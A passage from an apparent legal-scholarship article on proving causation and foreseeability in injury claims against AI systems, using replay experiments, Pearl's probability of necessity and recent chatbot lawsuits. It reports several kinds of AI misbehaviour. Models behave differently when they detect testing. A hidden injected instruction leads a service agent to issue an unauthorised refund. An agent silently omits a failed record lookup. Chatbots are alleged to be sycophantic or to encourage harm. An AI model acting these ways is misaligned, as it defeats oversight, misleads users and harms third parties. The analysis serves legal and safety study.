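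A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A replay can look like a test because the customer is fictional and the tools are stand-ins that send no real money or email. The expert can reduce this risk by restarting the agent from the exact recorded history up to the point of the change. After that, the expert has to supply the replies the customer and tools would have sent, and an unconvincing reply could alter the result.

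### Why identical training can produce different networks

Replay can show what a particular alternative network would have done, but not which network the developer would have had if it had trained the van properly. Training usually rewards a network for doing well on examples like those in its data. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on those examples while behaving differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification.

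D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the best-known demonstration in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 image-recognition networks identically except for the random seed, which affects details such as the starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate on a standard set of photographs, at 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. But on average, two of them disagreed on 16 per cent of those photographs, and on 51 per cent of a harder set that showed objects in unusual positions and settings. The networks were right on only 26 per cent of the harder set, so many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, although which mistake a network makes can still matter to an injured person.

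Robots show the same effect in their movements. For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four copies of one model on the same 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket. Their errors on demonstrations kept out of training differed by about 1 per cent. On the real arm, one copy started moving in all ten of its trials and the others in six, three and two. Some of this was luck, because a companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), found that testing the same trained model twice gave results that differed by two successes in ten on average. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those among the four copies about 4 per cent of the time. For another of the four model types Cowling tested, the differences between copies were small enough to be chance.

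Two training runs of the driving planner in *PRISM* (2026) varied significantly, especially in how often they collided. Three runs of the planner in *CLOVER* (2026) finished within 0.02 points of one another on a standard benchmark, but a benchmark score is an average over many scenes, and D'Amour and colleagues' networks had nearly equal averages too. The woman's case depends on a single scene, probably an unusual one.

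Larger language models may be more consistent across training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became similar again late in training, and did so faster with size, while smaller ones never did. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. Further training can introduce new variation. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model retrained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a measure of harmful answers, depending on the seed.

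Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that lawyers exaggerate the autonomy of AI. Kim writes that a system's input determines its output, and that the main difficulty is that causation is spread across the choices of many people. This fairly describes the van after training, because the same weights and the same readings will give the same action. It describes the training less well, because even if the developer had collected more dusk scenes, the van's behaviour on this road would still have depended partly on a random number that nobody chose for any reason.

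Sometimes a flaw in the data is serious enough that the seed hardly matters. In Cowling's experiments, one type of model almost never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a few seconds before the human operator did anything, and the model had apparently learned to stay idle too. After Cowling cut those seconds out and retrained it, successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Someone injured because such a robot froze could make a strong case that the idle seconds caused the injury. A developer's own retraining experiments may occasionally include a result this clear.

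Conversely, networks can differ internally and still act the same way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), researchers trained policies that they verified to behave identically, then looked for differences in which inputs mattered to each. Such differences are irrelevant to but-for causation, because replacing one of these policies with another would not have changed the harm.

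### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the but-for question into a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur. For the van:

PN = P(the alternative policy would have missed her | the deployed policy was running and hit her)

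The civil standard of more likely than not corresponds to a PN above one half.

Suppose an expert runs the crash many times and varies whatever the logs leave uncertain, such as the exact light and the woman's position to within a few centimetres. The deployed policy hits her in 62 per cent of the replays and the alternative hits her in 18 per cent. The excess fraction, the share of the deployed policy's hits that the alternative appears to remove, is:

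(0.62 − 0.18) / 0.62 = 0.71

This fraction is well above one half. It exceeds one half whenever the alternative's hit rate is less than half the deployed policy's, which here means below 31 per cent. Courts have used the same threshold in drug and toxic substance cases, often requiring that exposure at least doubled the risk. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites the silicone breast implant litigation, in which a federal court in California applied this rule when considering whether implants had caused a particular plaintiff's disease.

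The excess fraction equals PN only under two assumptions. One is no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects the harm differs systematically between the two groups. An expert who decides which policy runs in each replay can ensure this. Confounding is more likely in fleet records, because the deployer may have used the older software on darker roads.

Tian and Pearl show that the simple calculation can mislead when people choose for themselves. In their invented lawsuit, a man died after taking a drug. An experiment finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people who were given the drug and 14 per 1,000 who were not, so the excess fraction is only 0.125 and the manufacturer appears safe from liability. But among 2,000 people who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 users died and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. The experiment implies that 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if nobody had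 taken the drug, and the 28 non-users who died account for all of them. So neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and PN is 1.

The other assumption is called monotonicity. For the van it means that the alternative never hits the woman in circumstances where the deployed policy would have missed her. This is plausible for a speed limit. It is doubtful for a retrained network, which may have gained new faults along with its improvements. Without monotonicity, the replays give only a range. If p is the deployed policy's hit rate and q is the alternative's, Tian and Pearl's result is:

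max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is the lowest possible value of PN. In the main example, PN is between 0.71 and 1, so the woman succeeds with or without that assumption.

Her position is weaker if she blames the training and the retrained networks disagree. Suppose experts retrain the network several times with more dusk scenes, and the results hit her in anything from 10 to 45 per cent of replays:

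| Alternative's hit rate | Lowest PN (the excess fraction) | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 18% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 31% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.89 |

Her expert will present the network in the top row, and the developer's expert will present the one in the bottom row. The 0.27 figure does not prove that the training was harmless, because the true PN could be as high as 0.89. But she has the burden of proof, and a range that extends well below one half leaves the question unsettled.

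Averaging is a reasonable way to treat networks that differ only by chance. If five retrained networks hit her in 10, 18, 25, 38 and 45 per cent of replays, the mean is 27.2 per cent and the excess fraction is 0.56, just enough for her to win. The developer might object that two of the five, taken alone, would give a fraction too low for her to win. She could answer that a careful developer would have tested all five at dusk and released one of the better ones, rather than picking at random. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models explicitly for the behaviour that matters, since ordinary accuracy scores do not guarantee it. If the lack of such tests is part of the alleged defect, the world without the defect includes this selection as well as the training.

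More replays make the estimate more precise. With 50 replays of each policy, and 31 hits against 9, the excess fraction of 0.71 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85. With 100 replays of each and the same hit rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.81. Experts can usually run thousands of replays, but more replays won't correct a simulator that makes every pedestrian too easy to see.

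### Paired replays

The van really did hit the woman, so a reconstruction in which it misses her 38 per cent of the time must have left something out or got something wrong. The relevant replays are those that end as the real evening did. An expert can concentrate on them by pairing the runs, so that both policies face exactly the same light, sensor noise and pedestrian. Suppose 100 pairs turn out like this:

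| | Alternative hits | Alternative misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy hits | 15 | 47 |
| Deployed policy misses | 3 | 35 |

The overall rates are still 62 and 18 per cent, but the expert can now see that the alternative would not have hit her in 47 of the 62 replays that match what happened. PN is therefore 47/62, or 0.76. In three pairs only the alternative hits her, which violates monotonicity, but the expert no longer needs to assume it.

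Paired replays measure the probability of necessity (PN) directly if the simulator is accurate, if conditions are sampled according to how likely they are given the evidence, and if each policy always does the same thing in the same situation. A driving network with fixed weights normally meets the last requirement, but a language model that chooses words at random does not.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that when a policy is random, knowing how often it takes each action does not reveal what it would have done on a particular occasion. For example, the deployed policy and the alternative might each brake half the time, as if by tossing the same coin. If both brake on heads, the alternative hits everyone the deployed policy hits, and PN is 0. If the alternative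 brakes on tails instead, it saves all of them, and PN is 1, although the hit rates are unchanged. The paper chooses between such possibilities by adding a mathematical assumption about how the chance events line up, which an expert witness would have to defend in court. With language-model agents, it may be better to report the range of possible PN values, even though it is wide.

### When either of two failures would have been enough

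An accident can have more than one but-for cause. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) describes a car that overtakes while another accelerates towards it. Both drivers' actions were necessary for the collision, so each action is a but-for cause.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In the standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that each would have destroyed without the other. Whoever started one fire can say that the house would have burned anyway. In 1920, the Minnesota Supreme Court decided a case in which a fire started by a railway had merged with another. It allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage. The Restatement (Second) of Torts developed this idea into the substantial-factor test, under which a cause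 that contributed substantially counts even if another would have produced the same harm.

Courts have since used the phrase in several ways. Florida's test, as the judge in *Benavides* described it, combines the phrase with but-for causation. California judges instruct jurors that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial. The Third Restatement dropped the phrase from its general rules on causation because it had caused confusion. It kept the but-for test and added a separate rule that each of several sufficient causes is a factual cause. The substantial-factor test should not make up for weak evidence. If the woman's excess fraction is 0.27 and nothing else supports her claim, she has not shown that the training was a cause at all, so she cannot rely on the rule for several sufficient causes.

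The van could produce a true case of this kind if its network never commanded braking and the deployer had let the brakes wear out so badly that they would not have worked anyway. Fixing only one of these failures would not keep the van from hitting her, because stopping requires both a command to brake and working brakes. The developer and the deployer could therefore each truthfully say that its own failure made no difference.

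Joseph Halpern and Pearl devised a definition of "actual cause" that deals with many such cases. An expert lists the relevant events and the rules by which each depends on the others. The expert then changes one or more events, holds some of the others as they actually were, and checks whether the harm disappears. The set of changed events must be as small as possible. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses the usual example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and if the expert holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. The definition therefore counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's.

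In the van case, the definition's answer depends on which events the expert lists. If the list contains only the network's failure, the worn brakes and the collision, the expert has to correct both failures to prevent the harm, so both are part of the cause. The expert could also list a further event, in which the van tries to brake and the brakes fail. This event did not occur, because the van never tried to brake. If the expert holds that fact fixed and corrects the network, the van stops. The network's failure is then the whole cause, and the worn brakes are excluded, as Billy's rock was. Both lists are accurate, but the second requires the expert to imagine worn brakes that somehow do not fail. The deployer will defend that step, and the developer will attack it.

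In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to a simulated car steered by a neural network. They treated the network as a black box and found causes by removing obstacles from the track and rerunning the scene. For one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce it, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone changed nothing, but removing 1 and 3 together prevented the crash. An engineer who tested obstacles one at a time would have wrongly dismissed both 1 and 3. A court would want to remove alleged defects instead of obstacles, and the same method should work if the expert can switch each defect on and off. It will work much better for a speed limit or a sensor than for a training set.

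### Agents that make a series of decisions

Much of the recent work concerns software agents that fail after a long series of steps. Shah describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to break its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent decided to issue it in an earlier step. To find the decisive step, Shah's software keeps everything before a given step, reruns the model many times from that step, and counts how often the run still ends badly.

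Redoing an early step means redoing all the later ones too, which can make a harmless early step look important. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a new decision would still make a measurable difference. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead picks the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success, assuming somebody can say what the ideal action was. The two rules may pick different steps in the same run, but a court doesn't have to choose between them, since several steps can be but-for causes. The court needs to know about the developer's design as well as the agent's steps. If the alleged defect is the lack of a filter for hidden instructions, the expert should add a filter and replay the whole run.

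Such replays are still more convincing than asking another language model to read the transcript. In the benchmark results Shah cites, that approach identified the right step only about 14 per cent of the time. But Shah checked the replay method mainly on small artificial models with known answers. In one of these, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, so testing the steps separately counted the same harm twice. Shah's software corrected this by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of steps, which gave the two steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45.

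The Halpern-Pearl definition can also give the wrong answer when agents respond to each other. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. Under the definition, the antidote caused the survival, because the victim would have died if the expert removed the antidote and held the poisoning fixed. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. The researchers propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew when it acted. In simulated card games, correcting the older definitions' errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 per cent under one attribution method and up to 112 per cent under another. A replay that lets later agents decide again avoids this mistake, because the assassin would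 see no antidote and add no poison.

Du and Chen go furthest towards a legal use. Their system records signed messages between agents, discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, and applies the Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest. If two commands were each sufficient for the harm, each gets a responsibility score of one half. The scores are not shares of the damages and need not add up to one. Du and Chen prove that, for the kinds of incident they study, the method agrees with a test from tort scholarship under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

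Du and Chen also show how a dishonest company could exploit such a system. It could program its agent to give a dangerous command only when a message from a competitor's agent is present. The competitor's harmless message would then be a but-for cause of the injury, and an honest replay would give it the maximum score of 1. They propose recording separately whether each agent broke a rule that applied to it, and calling an agent culpable only if it did and the breach changed the outcome.

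## Foreseeability and proximate cause when behaviour surprises its makers

Even if the injured woman proves that the van would have missed her without the defect, she must also prove proximate cause, which usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. This requirement can help the developer of a learned policy, whose engineers may truthfully say that nobody expected the system to do what it did.

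### Where foreseeability enters a claim

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) finds foreseeability at three points in American negligence law: duty, breach and proximate cause. A defendant has a duty if the law requires it to take care to protect people like the plaintiff. The judge decides this question, often before trial, so a company that wins on duty can avoid a jury trial.

Judges have disagreed since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) about whether foreseeability helps determine duty or only proximate cause. A railway guard dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability matters only to proximate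 cause. Most state courts still consider foreseeability when they decide duty, although Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others have stopped.

To decide breach, the jury considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available, but not the exact injury that occurred. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk. The jury considers the actual injury only at proximate cause, when it compares that injury with the risk the defendant created.

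The parties to a strict product liability claim rarely argue about duty, but the Third Restatement's tests for design and warning defects both refer to foreseeable risks. A product can have a manufacturing defect even if the risk was unforeseeable, so foreseeability matters mainly to proximate cause in manufacturing defect claims.

Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. A chair maker should expect people to stand on the seat, but probably not to climb the back like a ladder. If the deployer sends the van down an unlit road outside its operational design domain, the developer will call this misuse. But after the Autopilot crashes, any developer would find it hard to claim that it had not expected customers to use a driving system on roads outside its domain.

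### The type of harm and the way it happens

Generally, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent and the exact way it happens need not be. Courts have applied this rule broadly. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, which Abungu cites, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another case he cites, from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Both courts held that the harm was foreseeable.

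The Third Restatement's volume on physical harm states the limit differently, making a defendant liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. This rule excludes some coincidental harms that pass the but-for test. In an 1899 Pennsylvania case, a tree fell on a speeding tram. The driver could still recover damages, because his speed had brought him to the tree at the wrong moment but had not made trees more likely to fall. Similarly, the absence of a dusk speed limit would probably not count as a proximate cause if a limit would only have delayed the van until the woman had crossed, but it would count if a slower van could have stopped in time.

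### How the level of description decides the outcome

Almost any accident is foreseeable if described generally enough and unforeseeable if described in enough detail. A van hitting a pedestrian is an obvious risk of putting vans on roads, but it may never have occurred to anyone that the network would misread a bicycle hung with bags at dusk. The woman's lawyers will describe the accident in general terms to argue that it was foreseeable, and the developer's lawyers will emphasize the details to argue that it wasn't.

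Suppose, as before, that the fleet injures eight pedestrians a year at dusk. If one in 40 of them is pushing a bicycle, and one in 50 of those bicycles is hung with bags, the same crash can look routine or almost impossible:

| Description of the accident | Expected frequency across the fleet |
|---|---|
| A van injures a pedestrian at dusk | 8 a year |
| A van injures a pedestrian at dusk who is pushing a bicycle | 1 every 5 years |
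| A van injures a pedestrian at dusk who is pushing a bicycle hung with bags | 1 every 250 years |

The developer could truthfully call the last of these a freak event. But the other seven injuries that year will also have unusual details, such as an umbrella held at an odd angle or a coat the colour of the road. If courts used the detailed description, the developer could have predicted that its vans would injure eight people and yet have foreseen none of the injuries. The test would then be useless for measuring responsibility, which is why courts look at the type of harm.

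If the harm is described very generally, as the machine somehow hurting somebody, foreseeability excludes nothing. No formal rule sets how general the description should be, and Abungu cites commentators who expect judges to disagree about similar AI accidents.

The best guide to how specifically a court should describe the accident is the precaution that the plaintiff says the developer should have taken. If she says the vans needed a speed limit at dusk, the developer had to foresee only that they would meet people at dusk, because the limit protects every pedestrian. If her sole complaint is that the training data lacked bicycles hung with bags, a detailed description is fairer, because the developer could have acted only by thinking of such bicycles. The same crash can therefore be foreseeable for one alleged defect and unforeseeable for another, which gives the plaintiff another reason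 to challenge the code around the network instead of its training.

### The argument from emergent behaviour

Some scholars think the foreseeability test does not work at all for learned systems. In 2015 Ryan Calo, a law professor, gave a well-known hypothetical example of a hybrid car that experiments with ways of saving fuel and learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery. One night it runs its petrol engine in the garage to charge itself, and the fumes kill the household. Nobody programmed the car to do this or imagined that it would. Curtis Karnow, a California judge, has also argued that traditional tort rules will be hard to apply to truly autonomous robots, because their makers cannot predict what they will do.

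Yavar Bathaee's argument, as Abungu summarises it, concerns the opacity of AI models, which can find patterns and solutions that no human could visualise. Bathaee doubts that a court can expect a "reasonable person" to foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that even when someone has handled an AI system carelessly, the system's unforeseeable action may break the causal link between the carelessness and the injury.

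Abungu replies that the unpredictability results from a choice developers make. The argument starts from abstraction, the engineering practice of defining a component by its inputs and outputs. In an example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from. An AI developer similarly specifies what should earn a high score and leaves the method to training. Abungu argues that developers do this because it makes their systems more accurate and capable, and that it would be unfair to let them use the resulting surprises as a defence.

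This argument is strong, but Abungu overstates it by denying that opacity is inherent in advanced AI. The more transparent alternatives Abungu lists include simple decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks. None of these could drive a van through a city as well as a large network can, or converse as well as a modern chatbot, so the practical alternative will often be not to sell the product. Abungu has a stronger reply to the objection that the whole industry builds systems this way, since courts have long held that a common practice can be careless.

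The conclusion does not depend on whether developers had a better option. A company that releases a system it cannot fully predict knows that some of the surprises will be harmful. Similarly, the owner of a tiger cannot escape liability by arguing that tigers are unpredictable. This argument is enough in the van case, because hitting a pedestrian is a familiar kind of harm even if the reason for it is new. It does not fully answer Calo's example, where the type of harm is also unexpected in a system meant to save fuel. A court would probably still call those deaths foreseeable, since running an engine in a closed garage is a well-known danger. But a developer would have a real defence if its agent injured someone in an unfamiliar way.

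Research can also turn a surprise into a known risk. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) studied why language models invent legal cases. They modelled a chatbot as a single "attention head", one of its many components, which weighs earlier words when choosing the next. They represented four kinds of content, such as correct legal argument and false citation, as short lists of numbers and calculated which kind would come next. After a prompt that mixed plain facts with an unsettled legal question, the simplified model repeated facts twice, produced correct argument six times and then switched to a false citation. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk.

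The calculation uses only four kinds of content and numbers chosen for the example, so it cannot show when a real chatbot will fail. Courts hardly need it to, because fabricated citations are already notorious. But it illustrates how the black-box defence may weaken once researchers can identify the conditions that make a failure likely, because a developer will then find it harder to call that failure an accident.

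### Abungu's proposal

Abungu would change negligence law only for personal injury claims against the maker of the AI agent that allegedly caused the injury. The proposal covers agents that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal set by a human, including those that can write and run their own code. Under the proposal, courts would keep the foreseeability rules that already favour plaintiffs. When deciding duty, they would consider broad categories of harm instead of the details of the particular accident. They would leave breach and proximate cause to the jury, which would still examine the facts closely.

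The effect would depend on the state. Oregon courts effectively presume that a duty exists, so nothing would change there. Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption, but judges there can set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where, according to Abungu, judges examine the particular facts before recognising a duty. Courts there would treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

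Abungu illustrates this with a hospital that uses an agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the family would have to show before trial that the developer could have foreseen this kind of scheduling error. The developer would answer that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable company could have anticipated. A judge might accept this and end the case. Under Abungu's rule, the family would need to show only that the agent malfunctioned or was misaligned and that someone suffered a personal injury.

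In a state that presumes a duty, the developer might instead argue that AI is too beneficial to healthcare to be burdened with open-ended obligations. Abungu would reject this argument because it describes nothing extraordinary.

The family would still have to prove that the developer was careless. They might argue that it should have made the agent get a nurse's approval before delaying an urgent operation. If the agent proposes 600 such delays a year and each review takes five minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours and cost $3,000 at $60 an hour. A jury could easily find this worthwhile, and the precaution would work whatever had gone wrong inside the agent. Proximate cause would then be fairly simple, because the review would be meant to prevent deaths from delayed surgery.

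Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that it is unreasonable to demand that people prevent injuries they could not foresee, and that doing so will not produce more care. Abungu answers that foreseeability would remain in the later stages and that compensation matters as well as deterrence. A general threat of liability might also encourage developers to choose more transparent systems. The first answer is the better one, because a duty only allows a case to reach trial, where a developer that took every sensible precaution could still win.

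Another objection is that the proposal would discourage useful innovation. Abungu replies that it covers only personal injury and leaves careful developers a defence. But going to trial is expensive even for a company that wins, and the proposal would make early dismissal much rarer. Abungu regards fewer early dismissals as a benefit, and notes that Kentucky moved away from detailed duty inquiries because its judges had been ending too many cases before trial.

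The proposal may also change less than it appears to. It does not cover strict liability, where duty is rarely the obstacle. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that duty depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, and California's took a similarly broad view in *Cabral v. Ralphs* (2011). Many of the leading cases on driving systems and chatbots come from these two states. States can also be hard to classify. Abungu puts New York among those that examine the particular facts, but also cites New York decisions as examples of courts removing foreseeability from duty.

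### When someone else's act intervenes

Another person often acts between the defect and the injury. If that act breaks the chain of causation, lawyers call it a superseding cause, and the defendant is not liable. This usually depends on whether the act was foreseeable. An act will not normally break the chain if the possibility of that act is what made the defendant's conduct dangerous. The distracted driver in *Benavides* is an easy example, because the plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot encouraged inattention and failed to detect it.

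Proximate cause is harder to establish for suicide, because courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person or had caused a mental illness that led to the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court allowed a claim if the defendant's negligence had produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted.

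The plaintiffs suing OpenAI seem to have this problem in mind. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. If a chatbot helped create the state of mind that led to a user's suicide, the user's decision is less clearly independent of the defect. If it only failed to help someone already determined to die, the company has a better defence under the older rule. Most conversations will probably fall between these extremes, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence claims will depend heavily on their facts.

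Foreseeability here also depends on how generally the events are described. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father says ChatGPT led him to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that a discussion of Greek ethics would contribute to a death, but it could more easily have foreseen that some vulnerable teenagers would have long conversations with ChatGPT about whether their lives were worth living.

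No court has yet resolved how the suicide rule applies to chatbots. The Character.AI case might have done so, but it ended in a settlement. The litigation over Stein-Erik Soelberg may test more than one rule, because the state case concerns his killing of his mother and the federal case concerns his own suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The courts could therefore treat the same conversations with ChatGPT as a proximate cause of one death but not the other. His mother, like the woman hit by the van, may have had no dealings with the product that allegedly contributed to her death.

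### Crimes by users

A company generally has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. But this rule mainly covers failures to help. If the company's own conduct increased the danger, another person's foreseeable crime or reckless act doesn't necessarily relieve it of liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a travelling disc jockey first. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest had made reckless driving foreseeable.

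Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University depends partly on this distinction. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people who died. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, spent months discussing his loneliness, extremist politics, guns and earlier school shootings with ChatGPT. He allegedly asked when the student union was busiest and learned that it was weekday lunchtimes, from 11.30 to 1.30. The shooting began just before noon on a Thursday. According to PBS, Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

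OpenAI's defence, Law360 reported, is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence describes the risk in detail, while Joshi's pleading describes it generally, alleging that ChatGPT tended to help people carry out bad acts, wittingly or not. Joshi also alleges that the conversations together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner planned an attack, and that ChatGPT should have refused to continue and alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police.

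The conversations are unusual evidence, since a gun shop or a library would rarely have a record of everything a customer said over several months. But most people who ask when a student union is busiest have harmless reasons. Joshi's case therefore depends on the combination of messages, and on whether OpenAI could have built a system that recognised such combinations without reporting many innocent users. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and did not encourage anything illegal (Fortune (2026)). This is mainly an argument about but-for causation, because Ikner might have found the same information with a search engine. It is a weaker response to Joshi's claim that months of flattery and apparent friendship emboldened Ikner.

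OpenAI's foreseeability argument is weaker in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there in February 2026 and then killed herself. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on newly unsealed court papers, says that OpenAI banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to contact the police and decided against it, so the danger had plainly occurred to them, whatever they thought would happen.

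OpenAI therefore relies on duty, arguing that it had no special duty to warn like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a particular person. The California Supreme Court recognised that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), but in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) it refused to hold that church counsellors who were not therapists had a duty to prevent suicide. OpenAI's comparison is reasonable if the complaint is only that OpenAI stayed silent. It does not address a claim that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, which is closer to the radio contest.

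According to IT之家, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a problem, so the plaintiffs can ask why so many refusals did not lead to further action. The plaintiffs blame an update in autumn 2025 for making violent material easier to obtain. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

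### Developers' documents as evidence of notice

A plaintiff who proves that the company knew of the danger can avoid much of the argument about what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Lawyers call this knowledge "notice". It helps prove negligence and failure to warn, and it can support punitive damages, as Tesla's knowledge did in *Benavides*.

Joshi alleges that in 2024 people inside OpenAI warned that GPT-4o's way of engaging users had made it sycophantic and manipulative, and that the company released it anyway. If she can prove this, the warnings would be powerful evidence in the cases about delusions and emotional dependence. They are less directly relevant to a claim that ChatGPT gave useful information to a gunman. A warning establishes notice of the risk it describes, and courts will have to decide how far that notice extends to related risks.

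AI developers now publish many such warnings themselves. A system card, which a developer releases with a model, describes the model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour in tests. If the card describes a failure, the developer will find it hard to claim that a later injury from the same failure was a surprise.

Suppose a developer discloses in a system card that its model sometimes fails to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. A hospital agent built on the model then cannot open a patient's allergy record, does not say so, and recommends a drug that injures her. The developer would struggle to argue that the omission was unforeseeable. If the developer had also reported that extra instructions made such omissions rarer, the patient could cite this as evidence that a precaution was available. But if the agent had instead confused two patients with similar names, the disclosure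 would be weak evidence that the developer had notice of that risk.

A more general admission is harder for a plaintiff to use. A developer might concede in a report on catastrophic risks that its tests could miss dangerous behaviour, or an outside reviewer might tell it so. A plaintiff could argue that the developer knew from then on that its testing was inadequate. The developer could answer that all testing has limits and that a report about catastrophes has little bearing on an ordinary injury. Such a statement alone looks like weak evidence of notice in most personal injury cases, though it might support a claim that the developer should have tested more before releasing its next model.

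### Whether this punishes disclosure

If plaintiffs can use system cards against the companies that publish them, the companies may publish less. Their lawyers might replace specific findings with vague statements that a model can behave unexpectedly, which would give the companies slight protection but leave readers with little information.

A company that finds a danger in testing has notice of it whether or not it publishes the finding, and plaintiffs can usually obtain the internal results through discovery. Hiding the danger also makes punitive damages more likely, while a clear warning may defeat a claim that the company failed to warn. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish information about how they assess catastrophic risks in new frontier models.

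The worry is more serious for testing than for publication, because a company might decide not to look for a problem that it would then have to fix or explain. Product liability law partly addresses this by holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applied this standard to asbestos companies and said they had a duty to test their products. A developer therefore risks liability if it remains ignorant of a danger that its competitors routinely test for and describe in their system cards. The risk is lower if it skips a new kind of test that nobody else has tried, but those tests are the most likely to reveal behaviour that would otherwise surprise everyone.

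## Dividing fault among developer, deployer, user and victim

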